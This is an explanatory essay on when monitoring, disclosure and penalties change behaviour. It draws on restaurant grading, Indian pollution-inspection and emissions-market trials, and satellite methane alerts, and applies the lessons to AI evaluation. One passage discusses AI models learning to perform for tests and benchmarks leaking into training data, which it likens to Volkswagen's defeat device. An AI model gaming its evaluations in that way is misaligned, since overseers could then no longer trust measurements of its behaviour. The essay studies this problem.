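# When measurement and verification change behaviour and policy: evidence from climate, health and emissions regulation, and its bearing on AI

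## What does it mean for a measurement to drive policy?

Governments and companies measure many hazards. Inspectors sample smoke from factory chimneys, satellites image methane over gas fields, laboratories count infections, and in recent years a few companies and institutes have tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The people who pay for this work usually hope that a polluter, a patient or a legislature will act differently because of the results. Sometimes they do, but quite often nobody acts on the results at all. Economists, lawyers and public health researchers have studied for decades when measurement changes behaviour and when it doesn't. People who work on AI governance (the rules, incentives and oversight that bear on how companies develop AI) now draw on this research when they argue about what testing AI systems could achieve.

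Nearly the same restaurant inspection can have different effects depending on whether diners see the result when they are deciding where to eat. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), which compares eighteen policies that compel companies or agencies to publish specific facts, discusses this example in its chapter *What Makes Transparency Work?* In most American communities at the time, inspectors' reports went into government files that diners never saw. Since 1998, Los Angeles County has made restaurants post the result in the window as a grade from A to C. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. The hospital finding is the hardest to attribute to the posted grades, because people also fall ill from food they cook at home.

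### A test for whether a reading matters

A measurement drives a decision if a different reading would have led to a different decision. Events alone may not show whether this is so. If a town tests its well, finds the water clean and does nothing, the test still drove the decision, provided that a bad result would have closed the well. If a minister settles on a policy in March and quotes a supporting figure in April, the figure did not drive the policy, because the minister had already decided.

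Researchers can't observe what a government would have done had a measurement come out differently, so they randomise who gets measured or compare similar cases with different results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) takes the second approach, using 30 American cities that had voluntarily run 73 randomised trials of "nudges", small changes to the wording or design of what a city sends its residents. The cities went on to adopt the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out from the same paper that cities adopted 25% of the changes whose estimated effect was negative. Cities were more likely to adopt a change if the trial had altered a letter they already sent than if it had introduced a new one. Cost does not seem to explain this,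 since DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern in electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They attribute it to organisational inertia. With only about twenty adoptions in the sample, the study could have missed a moderate influence of the trial results, but on average the results seem to have mattered less than whether the city already sent the letter.

The test needs care when people act before any reading exists. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) notes that once the law required chemical companies to report their toxic releases, some cut them before the public or the press had reacted. No particular reading caused these cuts, but the managers presumably expected to be treated differently for a high figure than for a low one. That expectation is enough for the measurement to meet the test.

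### Six terms

*Measurement* means obtaining a value for a quantity, as when a technician puts a probe into a mill's chimney and records the weight of soot in each cubic metre of gas. *Monitoring* is measurement repeated over time by a set procedure, such as using the same probe in the same chimney every Monday. *Detection* is finding that a particular hazard or violation is present, for instance that a Monday reading exceeds the limit in the mill's permit. *Attribution* is tracing a detected hazard to whoever is responsible, as when a chemist matches the soot over a town to one of its five mills.

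*Verification* means checking whether a party's claim is true, or whether it has complied with a rule, by means that party does not control. If the mill reports its own soot figures, a regulator can verify them by measuring the soot with her own probe. A *consequence* is whatever follows from a reading, such as a fine, lost sales, bad publicity, a quarantine or a new law. For a restaurant with a C grade in its window, the consequence is fewer customers.

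A measurement can exist without attribution or verification. An instrument can detect a methane plume above a gas field where several firms operate without showing which firm it came from. An AI company that publishes its own test scores has supplied a measurement, but the scores are not verified until an outsider can check them.

### The case for measurement as a lever

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose organisation Transluce builds tools for evaluating AI systems, made the optimistic argument in 2026. He thinks measurement serves three purposes.

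Measurement guides strategy. The Keeling curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, gave climate policy its foundation by showing that carbon dioxide was rising and how fast. For AI, he points to the research organisation METR, which estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete on its own, measured by how long they take a person.

Measurement also shifts incentives. Steinhardt gives the example of satellite imagery that ties methane leaks to particular operators, who he says now repair major leaks within days. Most satellite alerts about methane still go unanswered, however. He would like public scores for faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so that AI developers compete on those scores as car makers came to compete on fuel economy.

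Measurement also makes rules enforceable. The chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, gave American regulators repeatable fuel-economy figures and so made fuel-economy standards possible. Instruments that continuously measure a chimney's emissions made possible emissions markets, in which a plant must hold a permit for every tonne it emits. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, but Steinhardt argues that without reproducible test suites, developers largely define how their own systems are measured.

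He concludes from this that political will is only part of what holds governance back. He thinks voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack measurement infrastructure, cheap evaluation tools and well-specified policy options. *Position* (2024), a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, had already described a gap between the technical tools that regulation depends on and those that exist.

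Some rules almost certainly cannot work without a measuring instrument. A regulator cannot charge a plant by the tonne, for example, without measuring the tonnes. Whether building the instrument helps bring the rule about is a less certain, empirical question. This is plausible because a cheap and unintrusive check makes regulating easier, and politicians may then be more willing to do it. But Steinhardt's historical cases are mostly successes. Judging the claim also requires cases where the instrument worked and nothing followed, and the city trials suggest that these are not rare.

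### How published information reaches a decision

Fung and colleagues describe in more detail the steps between a published figure and a changed practice. The law compels a company or agency, the discloser, to publish information. Users, who may be customers, investors or neighbours, take in the information, and some of them choose differently. The discloser notices and changes what it does. The cycle can break at any of these steps, and in their cases it usually breaks because the information never becomes part of how anyone routinely makes decisions.

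Users must find the information worth having and be able to understand it. Its format and the time and place it appears must also fit the way they already choose. A restaurant's grade, posted in its window, meets all these conditions with almost no effort from the diner. By contrast, one study found that workers could understand only about 60% of the information in the safety sheets that American employers must post about hazardous chemicals. Even a worker who understands every line may have no other job to go to and no way of persuading the manager to switch chemicals. Sometimes an intermediary uses information that individuals don't. Few mortgage applicants look up a bank's lending record, but community groups do, and they use it when the bank wants to merge and needs a regulator's approval.

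Similar conditions apply to the organisations that disclose information. Buyers' choices must affect something the company cares about, and managers must be able to see the change and work out its cause. A hospital may lose patients without learning that its published death rates were the reason. Car makers cannot respond quickly when sales of a rollover-prone model fall, because a design cycle often takes three to four years. American law requires large employers to give sixty days' notice before closing a plant, but they have made the decision long before then, so workers' responses to the notice are unlikely to change it.

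Fung and colleagues examined eight policies closely and rated only corporate financial reporting and restaurant grades high with both users and disclosers. The ratings are their own judgements from case studies, and another team might have rated some policies differently. Fung and colleagues also distinguish policies that have effects from policies that are effective. If nutrition labels lead shoppers to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed behaviour without reducing heart disease. The different-reading test can detect the change in behaviour, but not whether the hazard shrank.

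Researchers disagree about whether disclosure changes companies' behaviour through users' choices. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article built on case studies, finds that rules forcing companies to publish environmental information often fail to change behaviour, that persuasion and market pressure do not drive the change that does occur, and that rules backed by a legal mechanism show the most promise. *Does Climate Disclosure Work to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* expresses more hope for climate disclosure, concluding with "cautious optimism". The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because even Fung and colleagues rate toxic-release reports as poorly embedded in most users' decisions, since hardly anyone consults them when renting a flat. Where customers cannot see a company's pollution, some other consequence has to change its behaviour, and the obvious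 candidate is a penalty.

### When a penalty is enough

Suppose a plant can stop polluting at a cost *c*. If it carries on, there is a chance *p* that the regulator detects the violation, a chance *q* that a detected violation leads to a penalty, and a penalty of size *F*. A plant that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, will abate if

p × q × F > c

Take a penalty of 1,000 and an abatement cost of 100.

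| Chance of detection (p) | Chance that detection brings a penalty (q) | Expected penalty | Does the plant abate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0.02 | 20 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 10 | No |
| 1 | 0.2 | 200 | Yes |

Perfect detection multiplies the expected penalty by twenty, but the plant still saves 80 by polluting, even after the expected penalty, so it has no reason to stop. A tenfold rise in the chance of punishment is also too little by itself. Only the two changes together raise the expected penalty above the cost of abatement. Field trials in the Indian city of Surat came close to testing this contrast. Improving only detection or only punishment cannot close the gap. With detection at 0.05, even certain punishment yields an expected penalty of just 50. With punishment at 0.02, perfect detection would need a fine above 5,000 or an abatement cost below 20. Cheaper technology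 can lower the abatement cost, and Steinhardt treats falling costs as a second lever alongside measurement.

The formula assumes that clean plants are never penalised. If an unreliable instrument flags every dirty plant but also 40% of clean ones, cleaning up lowers a plant's chance of being flagged only from 1 to 0.4. In the bottom row of the table, abatement then saves the plant 0.6 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 120, which is still just enough. If the instrument flagged 80% of clean plants, the saving would drop to 40 and the plant would keep polluting. The different-reading test applies here to the plant's own choice, since the treatment it expects has to depend on what it emits.

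*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in India in which raising *p* alone increased compliance only slightly. An environmental regulator doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. According to Pande (2014), in an earlier version of the study, these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for violating the standards. But the regulator largely reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, which random visits seldom reached. As a result, Duflo and colleagues estimate, the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

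Better information was still useful to this regulator. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, these targeted inspections produced three times as much abatement as the same number assigned at random. But the regulator knew little about which plants were dirty, and the same model implies that better monitoring would have cut emissions. Monitoring is more useful where regulators are already likely to punish the violations they detect.

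A plant can also change the reading without cutting its pollution. If a trick that hides the violation costs 30, the plant in the bottom row will pay 30 rather than 100. Volkswagen's engineers did something similar with software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance during it. Disclosure rules can lead to subtler versions of this. Weil and colleagues write that hospitals required to publish some aspects of patient safety may turn away high-risk patients.

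Any measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, as the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975. In *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that this problem is worse for AI than for anything regulators have measured before. Developers can game a test, but a model can also learn to perform for it without anyone instructing it to. The paper goes too far in claiming that models adapt during an evaluation, since in most evaluations the model stays fixed and adapts only through later training. Its conclusion still holds, because developers do train with benchmarks in view and test questions have leaked into training data. This is also a problem for Steinhardt's programme, which relies on the kind of measure that becomes less reliable, a public score that developers compete on.

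### Six hypotheses

These arguments suggest six conditions under which a measurement should change what people do. The conditions are hypotheses, and some may be unnecessary. Some may also substitute for others, as a very large fine can make up for a small chance of having to pay it.

1. **The hazard can be attributed.** A penalty or a boycott needs a target. The condition may not hold for strategy, since the Keeling curve names no polluter.
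2. **The reading is believed.** If the people who would act suspect the instrument, or whoever paid for it, they can treat a bad figure and a good one alike.
3. **It reaches someone able to act.** The handbook *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), which Jamison, Breman, Measham and colleagues edited, quotes the slogan "What gets measured gets done". Its definition of disease surveillance is more demanding, and includes getting the data promptly to those responsible for control.
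4. **A consequence follows.** It can be a fine, but lost customers or a new policy would serve. A case where behaviour changed and nobody expected any consequence would count against this one.
5. **The response is affordable.** This is *c* in the inequality. A school without money cannot shrink its classes, however clearly parents ask for it.
6. **The test is hard to game.** Faking a good reading has to cost more than earning one.

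## Does monitoring cut pollution without a penalty attached?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, monitoring alone made little or no measurable difference to emissions. Between 2009 and 2021, economists ran three randomised trials with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board inspected some factories more often, later had some install continuous monitors, and finally charged some for the emissions their monitors recorded. Only the charge produced a clear fall in emissions compared with similar plants. Because the same agency took part in all three trials, the difference is hard to attribute to one regulator being more capable than another.

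### Twice as many inspections

Gujarat limits the concentration of pollution leaving a plant. For particulates (soot and dust), the limit is typically 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas, and officers check it by visiting the plant and taking a sample. Before the inspection trial, they visited about half as often as the rules required. Duflo and colleagues gave the state pollution board the resources to raise inspections to the required minimum at a random half of 960 heavily polluting plants.

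A separate survey at the end of the trial measured the plants' pollution. The share of plants meeting the standards was 4 percentage points higher in the group with extra inspections, a gap that chance would produce about 9% of the time. Average pollution did not fall significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants close to the limit, where changes had little effect on the city's air.

The board largely reserved its costly penalties for plants emitting at least five times the limit, which random visits seldom reached. The main penalty was cutting off a plant's water and electricity, which closed it for a median of 24 days. A plant at twice the limit could therefore expect little more than a citation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the average inspection cost a plant about $2,650 under the board's usual practice and $1,340 in the group with extra visits.

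The estimate that inspections targeted by the board were three times as effective as random ones depends on a model of how plants respond to the threat of inspection, because the lottery did not compare equal numbers of targeted and random visits. It is plausible, though, since officers who chose their own targets went to the plants they suspected were the worst polluters, where a visit could end in closure.

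### Monitors without fines

An inspector samples a chimney for about half an hour, while a continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) sends readings all day. If the board mainly lacked good information, these monitors should have helped a great deal.

*Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this idea at 373 plants in the city of Surat, nearly all of them textile mills. After a pilot at eleven plants, a lottery decided when each of the others had to install a monitor. The main comparison was between the 141 plants in the earliest randomised phase and the 139 in the last. By the end, 97% of the early plants still operating were sending readings to the board, while none of the late ones were.

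It took years to get reliable readings. The early phase began in 2014, but its plants only started to pass calibration in July 2017. To calibrate a monitor, technicians compare its signal with a manual sample and set the factor that converts one into the other. Plants paid the vendors who did this, and in 2017 the board noticed that the monitors consistently showed less pollution than earlier manual inspections had. Independent calibrations produced very different factors and much higher emissions readings. After that, the monitors closely matched manual samples, which is good evidence that they were accurate while a technician was there to take the sample, but weaker evidence that they were accurate at other times.

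From March 2018 the board responded to the readings in escalating steps. Each week it identified the five plants with the worst emissions and the five sending the least data. A plant on either list got a text message and an email. A plant listed for a second week in a row got a letter, and a third week led to a meeting. After four weeks an officer visited and took a manual sample, and if that sample exceeded the limit, the board issued a formal notice that could lead to closure.

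So plants did face a penalty, but a remote one. Only a manual sample had legal standing, and the monitor's readings could at most prompt an officer to collect one. A plant could exceed the limit every day without hearing from the regulator, as long as five others were worse. The visits also started only in September 2018, three months before the final survey began.

That survey found no significant difference in pollution between the early and late plants. Trained observers also found no significant difference using a cruder measure, comparing the colour of the smoke with a printed chart from outside the plants. Plants with monitors were no more likely to have bought new pollution-control equipment.

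The trial is decent evidence that monitors did not sharply cut pollution at the typical plant, but it could have missed a modest effect, or one confined to the dirtiest plants. Greenstone and colleagues had planned for 350 plants, enough to detect a fall of about 20%. They ended with usable samples from about 240, and the readings varied far more than they had assumed. In the analysis of raw concentrations, even a 40% reduction lies within the margin of error. A second analysis uses logarithms, which give less weight to a few very dirty chimneys. Its margin of error excludes a reduction of more than about 14%.

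However, both groups became much cleaner. The average concentration fell from 338 milligrams per cubic metre at the start to 185 at the end, a larger drop than any the trials could explain. EPIC India, the Indian arm of the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, suggests that plants in the later phases cut pollution early because they expected their emissions to become visible soon. By the final survey, 40% of these plants had installed a monitor. If this is right, monitoring worked but the trial could not detect it. The late plants may also have been reacting to the prospect of the emissions market the monitors were meant to support, or to something unrelated. Nobody tracked a group of plants outside the rollout, so the trial cannot show which explanation is right.

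EPIC India calls the results "mixed, though largely positive", partly because the board sent more letters and warnings. That seems generous, because the main question was whether emissions would fall.

The trial matters beyond Surat because its conditions are typical of India. In 2014 the national regulator ordered large plants in 17 industries to install continuous monitors. State boards can use the readings to decide where to send officers, but not as the legal basis for a sanction. In practice, the boards make little use of the readings in enforcement.

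### Adding a price to the readings

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, report what happened when the board attached money to the monitors. This second trial drew 318 plants from the same Surat sample, and the board required all of them to have monitors. A lottery put 162 into a new emissions market and left 156 under the old rules. The market worked like this:

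1. The board set a cap on the total weight of particulates that the 162 plants could emit together. It began at 280 tonnes per 30 days, and the board lowered it in steps to 170 once the readings showed that the first cap was too loose.
2. It issued permits, each good for one kilogram during one period of four to six weeks. Plants received 80% of them free, in proportion to the size of their boilers, and the board offered the other 20% for sale.
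3. Plants traded permits at a weekly auction, at prices that the board kept between 5 and 100 rupees.
4. The monitors added up what each plant emitted over the period.
5. Plants then had a week to buy any permits they still lacked. After that, the board fined them 200 rupees for each kilogram without a permit.
6. The board required every plant to pay a deposit in advance, usually 200,000 rupees. It took any fine from this deposit, which the plant then had to top up.

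Trading permits lets plants that can cut pollution cheaply do more of the cutting. Greenstone and colleagues illustrate this with two real plants under invented names. If each may emit 1,090 kilograms, cutting the last kilogram needed to meet that limit costs Surat Polyfilm about 6 rupees and Mahadev Textiles about 14. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, Surat Polyfilm does better by cutting to 366 kilograms and selling its spare permits, while Mahadev buys permits and emits 1,814. Their combined emissions stay the same, and both save money.

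The fine was also much larger than the cost of complying. Permits sold for between 5 and 16 rupees and the fine was 200, so a plant had reason to comply even if it thought the chance of being caught and made to pay was only about one in ten. The actual chance was close to one, because a monitor was running and the board already held the plant's deposit.

Two plants tested the rule in the first period. One emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456, and had not paid its deposit. The board ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying the deposit and a fine of 652,000 rupees. The fine came to 200 rupees for each of the 3,260 missing permits, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. The other plant also paid. Greenstone and colleagues think these early cases helped convince the remaining plants that the rule would be enforced.

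Over ten periods, plants held enough permits in 99% of cases, counting each plant in each period as one case. The figure drops to 97% without the extra permits that the board gave to some plants that had closed during the pandemic. Their monitors had sent no data, so the plants were recorded as having large emissions that never occurred. Before the market began, only 66% of the same plants met the concentration limit. The two rates measure compliance with different rules, though, and a plant can comply with the market by buying permits without becoming any cleaner.

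Emissions are the better test, and they were 20% to 30% lower in the market group than among plants under the old rules. The estimate varies with how missing readings are handled. The analysis used logarithms, and converting its main estimates exactly to percentages gives a range of about 18% to 27%.

### Why both groups needed monitors

Both the market plants and the control plants had monitors, so any effect of managers seeing their own readings or feeling watched should have been much the same in both groups. The difference in their emissions therefore reflects what the board did with the readings.

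In an online appendix to the market study, Greenstone and colleagues test the assumption that monitors alone have no effect on pollution. They reanalyse the earlier rollout using the board's routine samples from 197 plants. Again they find no detectable effect of installing a monitor, but the margin of error includes reductions of up to about 21%. That range overlaps with the lower estimates of the market's effect, so the evidence that the rule mattered comes mainly from comparing groups within the second trial.

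The market changed several things at once, however. It limited the total weight emitted over a month instead of the concentration measured during a visit, let plants trade permits, and replaced occasional, unpredictable closures with fines that rose with the size of the violation. The cap also turned out to be stricter than the old limits, and the board tightened it after seeing how cheap permits were. Greenstone and colleagues credit the fall in emissions to the stricter cap as well as to better compliance, so we can't tell from the trial how much a plain fine on the old concentration limit would have achieved.

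It helped that most plants could respond cheaply. Nearly all already owned pollution-control equipment, because the old rules required it, and could cut emissions by running it more or maintaining it better. Spending on new equipment did not rise. For the same total emissions, the running costs of abatement were an estimated 11% lower under the market than under the old rules. The monitors cost about $5,000 per plant per year, much more than the change in abatement costs. But Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the longer lives from cleaner air would be worth at least 25 times the total cost of expanding the market across Surat.

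Neither trial tested strict penalties without good monitors. Chile came closer when it set up a market in particulate emissions that it couldn't measure properly. Its regulator based each plant's obligations on the capacity of its boilers, which doesn't change when a plant fits a filter or switches to a cleaner fuel, so plants got no credit for doing either. Most ways of cutting particulates work after the fuel has burned, so the rule didn't reward the cheapest options. The market eventually shut down.

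### Making a silent monitor expensive

When plants must pay for the pollution their monitors record, a plant can save money if its monitor breaks. The board therefore filled in missing readings, using higher values the more data a plant failed to send.

| Share of the week's readings received | Value used for the missing time |
|---|---|
| More than 95% | The chimney's own average for that week |
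| 80–95% | Its 75th percentile for that week |
| 50–80% | Its 90th percentile for that week |
| 1–50% | Its 90th percentile over the three months before the period |
| Less than 1% | A flat 8.08 kilograms an hour |

At the flat rate, a plant whose monitor sent no data for 30 days would have to buy permits for about 5,800 kilograms of emissions, although the average plant emitted only about 1,000 kilograms a month. Market plants sent data more reliably than control plants, which faced no such charge, but the control plants had largely caught up by the end.

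Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from American power stations. Each station must hold a permit for every ton it emits, as measured by continuous monitors. If a reliable monitor drops out briefly, the operator fills the gap with the average of the readings on either side. For longer gaps and less reliable monitors, the operator must use high readings from the recent past or, in the worst case, the highest concentration the unit could produce. The station needs permits for these estimated emissions too, so the owner has a reason to repair the monitor quickly. A station that runs short of permits pays a fixed fine for each excess ton and must also make up the shortfall from later permits. Because the monitors, the cap and the fines were introduced together, the programme's record cannot show what effect the monitors would have had alone.

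Surat's version of the rule has a weak spot. A plant that sends 96% of its readings has its missing hours filled with its own average, so it could stop reporting for several hours a week, when it is dirtiest, and pay nothing extra. A later section covers whether polluters do this. Greenstone and colleagues cannot observe what plants emitted when data were missing, but they test how much it might matter. If market plants emitted at their 80th percentile during those hours and control plants at their average, the market still cut emissions by a statistically significant amount. If market plants emitted at their 90th percentile, the effect is no longer distinguishable from zero, but that would take rather systematic cheating. Making the same pessimistic assumption about both groups increases the estimated effect, because control plants were missing more data.

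A harder problem is that the main estimates come from the same monitors that were used to set the fines. Only market plants, not control plants, gained from a low reading, so if some of them tampered with their monitors, the result would look like cleaner air. The false calibrations of 2017 happened when much less money depended on the readings, so the possibility is worth taking seriously, although regular independent calibration would make tampering harder.

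### Publicity in place of a fine

Neither Surat trial tested the effect of publishing plants' emissions readings. The readings went to the board, and Greenstone and colleagues mention publication only as something that continuous monitoring would make possible. Owners who ignore a private letter might still care if a newspaper named their plant.

The longest-running attempt to cut pollution through publicity is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Since the late 1980s, American manufacturers have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. The inventory sets no limit on releases, so companies face no penalty under it for reporting large amounts. Reported releases still fell substantially in the following years.

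It is hard to know how much of the fall publicity caused. Large manufacturers entered the scheme together, so there is no similar group outside it to compare them with, and other environmental rules were tightening in the same years. Companies also report their own figures, often from estimates, so some of the reported decline may not be real. The inventory makes it plausible that publicity can act as a penalty, at least for companies with a reputation to lose, but the evidence is much weaker than random assignment by lottery would provide.

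In 2017 the pollution board of Maharashtra, the state south of Gujarat, began to publish ratings of industrial plants, from one star for the dirtiest chimneys to five for the cleanest. The ratings avoid two weaknesses of the American inventory, because they are based on samples taken from chimneys and a star is easier to understand than a table of chemicals. Whether they cut pollution depends on who reads them. A dyeing mill that sells cloth to wholesalers may have few customers who would pay more for cloth from a five-star plant, but it might well worry about a bank, a neighbour or an inspector seeing a one-star rating. To measure the effect, the board would need to compare rated plants with similar plants whose ratings it had not published.

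### Longer periods and other regulators

The market trial covered about one year of trading over eighteen months, interrupted by the pandemic. The board brought the control plants into the market in September 2022, so a long comparison was no longer possible. Greenstone and colleagues expect the benefits to grow, because plants will have time to invest in better equipment and the board can keep lowering the cap. That is reasonable, but plants will also have time to learn how to cheat on monitoring, and a tighter cap makes cheating more profitable.

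The trial also had unusual support from the researchers, who had worked with the board for about a decade, helped write the market's rules and sat on the committee that oversaw it. The board has since opened a second market in Ahmedabad, the state's largest city, and how well that market runs may be better evidence of what an ordinary regulator can manage.

Better readings could help a regulator a lot if it already fines most of the violations it finds, so Surat does not show that monitors alone never work. The Gujarat board could see far more than before, but the law did not let it punish the violations it saw, and the plants seem to have understood this.

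## Why do most satellite methane alerts go unanswered?

Governments now receive satellite data on methane, much as the Gujarat board received data on soot from Surat's monitors, and most do just as little with it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which notifies a government when a satellite detects a large plume over one of its oil or gas sites. By June 2026, MARS had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, and UNEP (2026) put the response rate at 13%.

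Most satellite methane alerts go unanswered because some governments have named nobody to receive them, few operators have a legal duty to act on them, and many of the releases end before anyone could respond. These problems are now a bigger obstacle than the limits of the instruments.

### How a satellite measures a leak

Methane, the main component of natural gas, absorbs certain infrared wavelengths. A spectrometer on a satellite splits sunlight reflected from the ground into its wavelengths. A computer can turn the pattern of absorbed light into an image of the gas, according to EESI, an American environmental policy institute. The method needs sunlight, so it fails at night and under thick cloud. It also works less well over snow, mountains and open sea.

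*Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, a guide for governments from the International Energy Agency, describes the two kinds of instrument that UNEP's analysts use. Area mappers scan whole regions for raised methane levels and for single plumes above about 10,000 kilograms an hour. Point-source imagers cover less ground but have pixels about 30 metres wide, fine enough to pick out one facility.

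An image shows how much gas is in the air, and analysts still have to work out how fast it is escaping. The usual method needs the mass of extra methane in the plume (M), the wind speed (U) and the length of the plume (L):

leak rate = M × U / L

Suppose a plume 1,500 metres long contains 500 kilograms of methane, and the wind blows at 3 metres a second. The wind takes 500 seconds to carry gas from one end to the other, so the leak must be releasing 1 kilogram a second, or 3,600 kilograms an hour. If the wind was actually blowing at 4.5 metres a second, the true rate is 5,400 kilograms an hour. Analysts usually take the wind speed from a weather model, so such errors are common. SMART-CH4, a European research project, reports that the method has a bias that varies with wind speed and that a neural network trained on simulated plumes can remove it. For the plumes detected in 2021, the correction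 changed individual estimates but left the average for each industry largely the same.

UNEP's analysts trace a plume to an operator by comparing it with ordinary satellite photographs and databases of facility owners. I expect this is easy at an isolated well and harder where several companies work side by side or the ownership records are out of date.

### What satellites find and what they miss

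In October 2026 a Stanford-led team published the largest controlled test of methane-sensing satellites so far, in *Nature*. The team released methane 481 times in the Arizona desert during 2025 as 11 satellites passed overhead. Fifteen teams in nine countries then judged independently whether each image showed a plume and how much gas was escaping. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier test by the same group, which used only 82 releases.

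On clear days, instruments designed for methane detected 92% to 100% of the plumes, according to the universities' press release, idw's *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026). Instruments adapted from other uses detected 62% to 88%, and general-purpose land scanners detected 29% to 37%. Most estimates of the leak rate fell within 50% of the true figure, and overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out.

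That is accurate enough for an alert, because an operator should inspect the site whether it is leaking 2,000 or 3,000 kilograms an hour. The error would be a bigger problem for a government that wanted to charge by the tonne, as the Surat market did, because errors that cancel out across hundreds of plumes can still make an individual company's bill wrong.

Software alone is much less reliable. idw reports a false-alarm figure of 79% for AI-assisted analysis in the test. UNEP also uses an algorithm to scan new images, but at least two of its experts must confirm a plume before an alert goes out.

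Bright desert under a clear sky is about the easiest place for satellites to detect methane. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports that even there, the satellites needed a leak of roughly 50 to 200 kilograms an hour to detect it reliably. Smaller sources together account for a significant share of global emissions. Drones and handheld cameras can find many of them, but someone has to take them to the site.

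Satellites also miss large releases that happen between passes. Waldek reports in *Private satellites pinpoint methane emissions from oil, gas and coal facilities worldwide* that oil and gas sites observed by the satellite company GHGSat were emitting detectable methane only about 16% of the time. Such intermittent emissions make repairs hard to confirm from space. If an unrepaired site emits at this average rate, the next pass will find nothing 84% of the time, and five passes in a row will find nothing about 42% of the time, assuming each is independent of the last. A steady leak is much easier to check, since a single clear image without a plume is good evidence that it has stopped.

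### From alert to reply

Once the experts confirm a plume and match it to a facility, UNEP emails the government a report with the location, time, estimated leak rate and images. The email usually goes out one to seven days after the satellite pass. UNEP also writes directly to the operator if it belongs to the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary reporting scheme. The government is supposed to forward the report to the operator, find out what happened and tell UNEP. UNEP's analysts keep watching the site. Thirty days after the alert they publish the observation, so an operator that does nothing faces some publicity but no fine.

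The share of alerts that got a response rose sharply in 2025 and has changed little since. The first figure below comes from UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* and the second from Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks*, which covers UNEP's next annual review.

| Date | Alerts sent so far | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 1,200 | Just over 1% |
| October 2025 | More than 3,500 | 12% |
| June 2026 | More than 5,000 | 13% |

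UNEP counts an alert as answered when somebody investigates it and sends back information, so a letter explaining that the release was planned counts as much as a repair. The count can also miss repairs, because a company that fixes a leak without telling anyone is treated as having ignored the alert.

UNEP counts repairs separately, as "mitigated" sources. On 12 November 2026 it announced that the total had reached 46 sources in 13 countries (statement reprinted in Business News This Week, 2026). One source can trigger many alerts, so dividing 46 by 5,000 does not give the share of alerts that lead to a repair. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 5,600 plumes from just over 1,500 sources, or nearly four plumes per source. Operators or governments had explained the cause at more than 170 of these sources,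 about 11%.

Dividing by the number of sources doesn't give a proper repair rate either, because many sources had nothing to repair. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, who work on the alert system, write that most plumes that received feedback came from short events the operator had permission for, such as planned maintenance or an emergency release. This explanation comes from operators and governments, who have an interest in giving it, and an image can rarely show why gas was escaping. It fits the finding that most oil and gas sites emit intermittently. But a permitted release still warms the climate, and some operators could presumably burn or capture the gas instead.

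The count of mitigated sources also depends on what qualifies. In an abstract for a May 2026 conference, Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues count nearly 25, excluding temporary fixes and work still in progress. Baker reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that UNEP's total that month was 41. Only six of those sources had stopped emitting in 2026, so new repairs can't explain the whole difference. UNEP may have confirmed some older cases in the meantime, or the two counts may use different standards.

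### Which countries answer

Giving one official the job of reading the alerts seems to help. UNEP asks each government to nominate a "focal point" to receive them and contact the operator, and by early 2026, 24 countries had done so. In these countries, nearly a third of emission sources get a response, according to the IEA. In the 14 countries that have received alerts but not nominated anyone, the rate is 2%, and nine of them have never responded. Without a focal point, UNEP sends the report to the country's diplomatic representative, and it may not reach anyone who can contact the operator.

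The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a government that already means to act is more likely to name an official. A better test would be whether responses rise after a country names one, compared with countries that haven't. Naming an official is not enough by itself, since most sources in countries that have done so still get no response.

Technical capacity seems to affect whether a country answers alerts less than one might expect. Yemen, after years of civil war, has a response rate close to 100%, as do Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Iraq and Libya passed 80% between June and November 2026. But a country that receives only a few alerts can easily reach a high rate, and replying to an alert takes much less expertise than repairing a well. New Energy World quotes UNEP as blaming "technical barriers" for unanswered alerts in some countries and a lack of priority in others.

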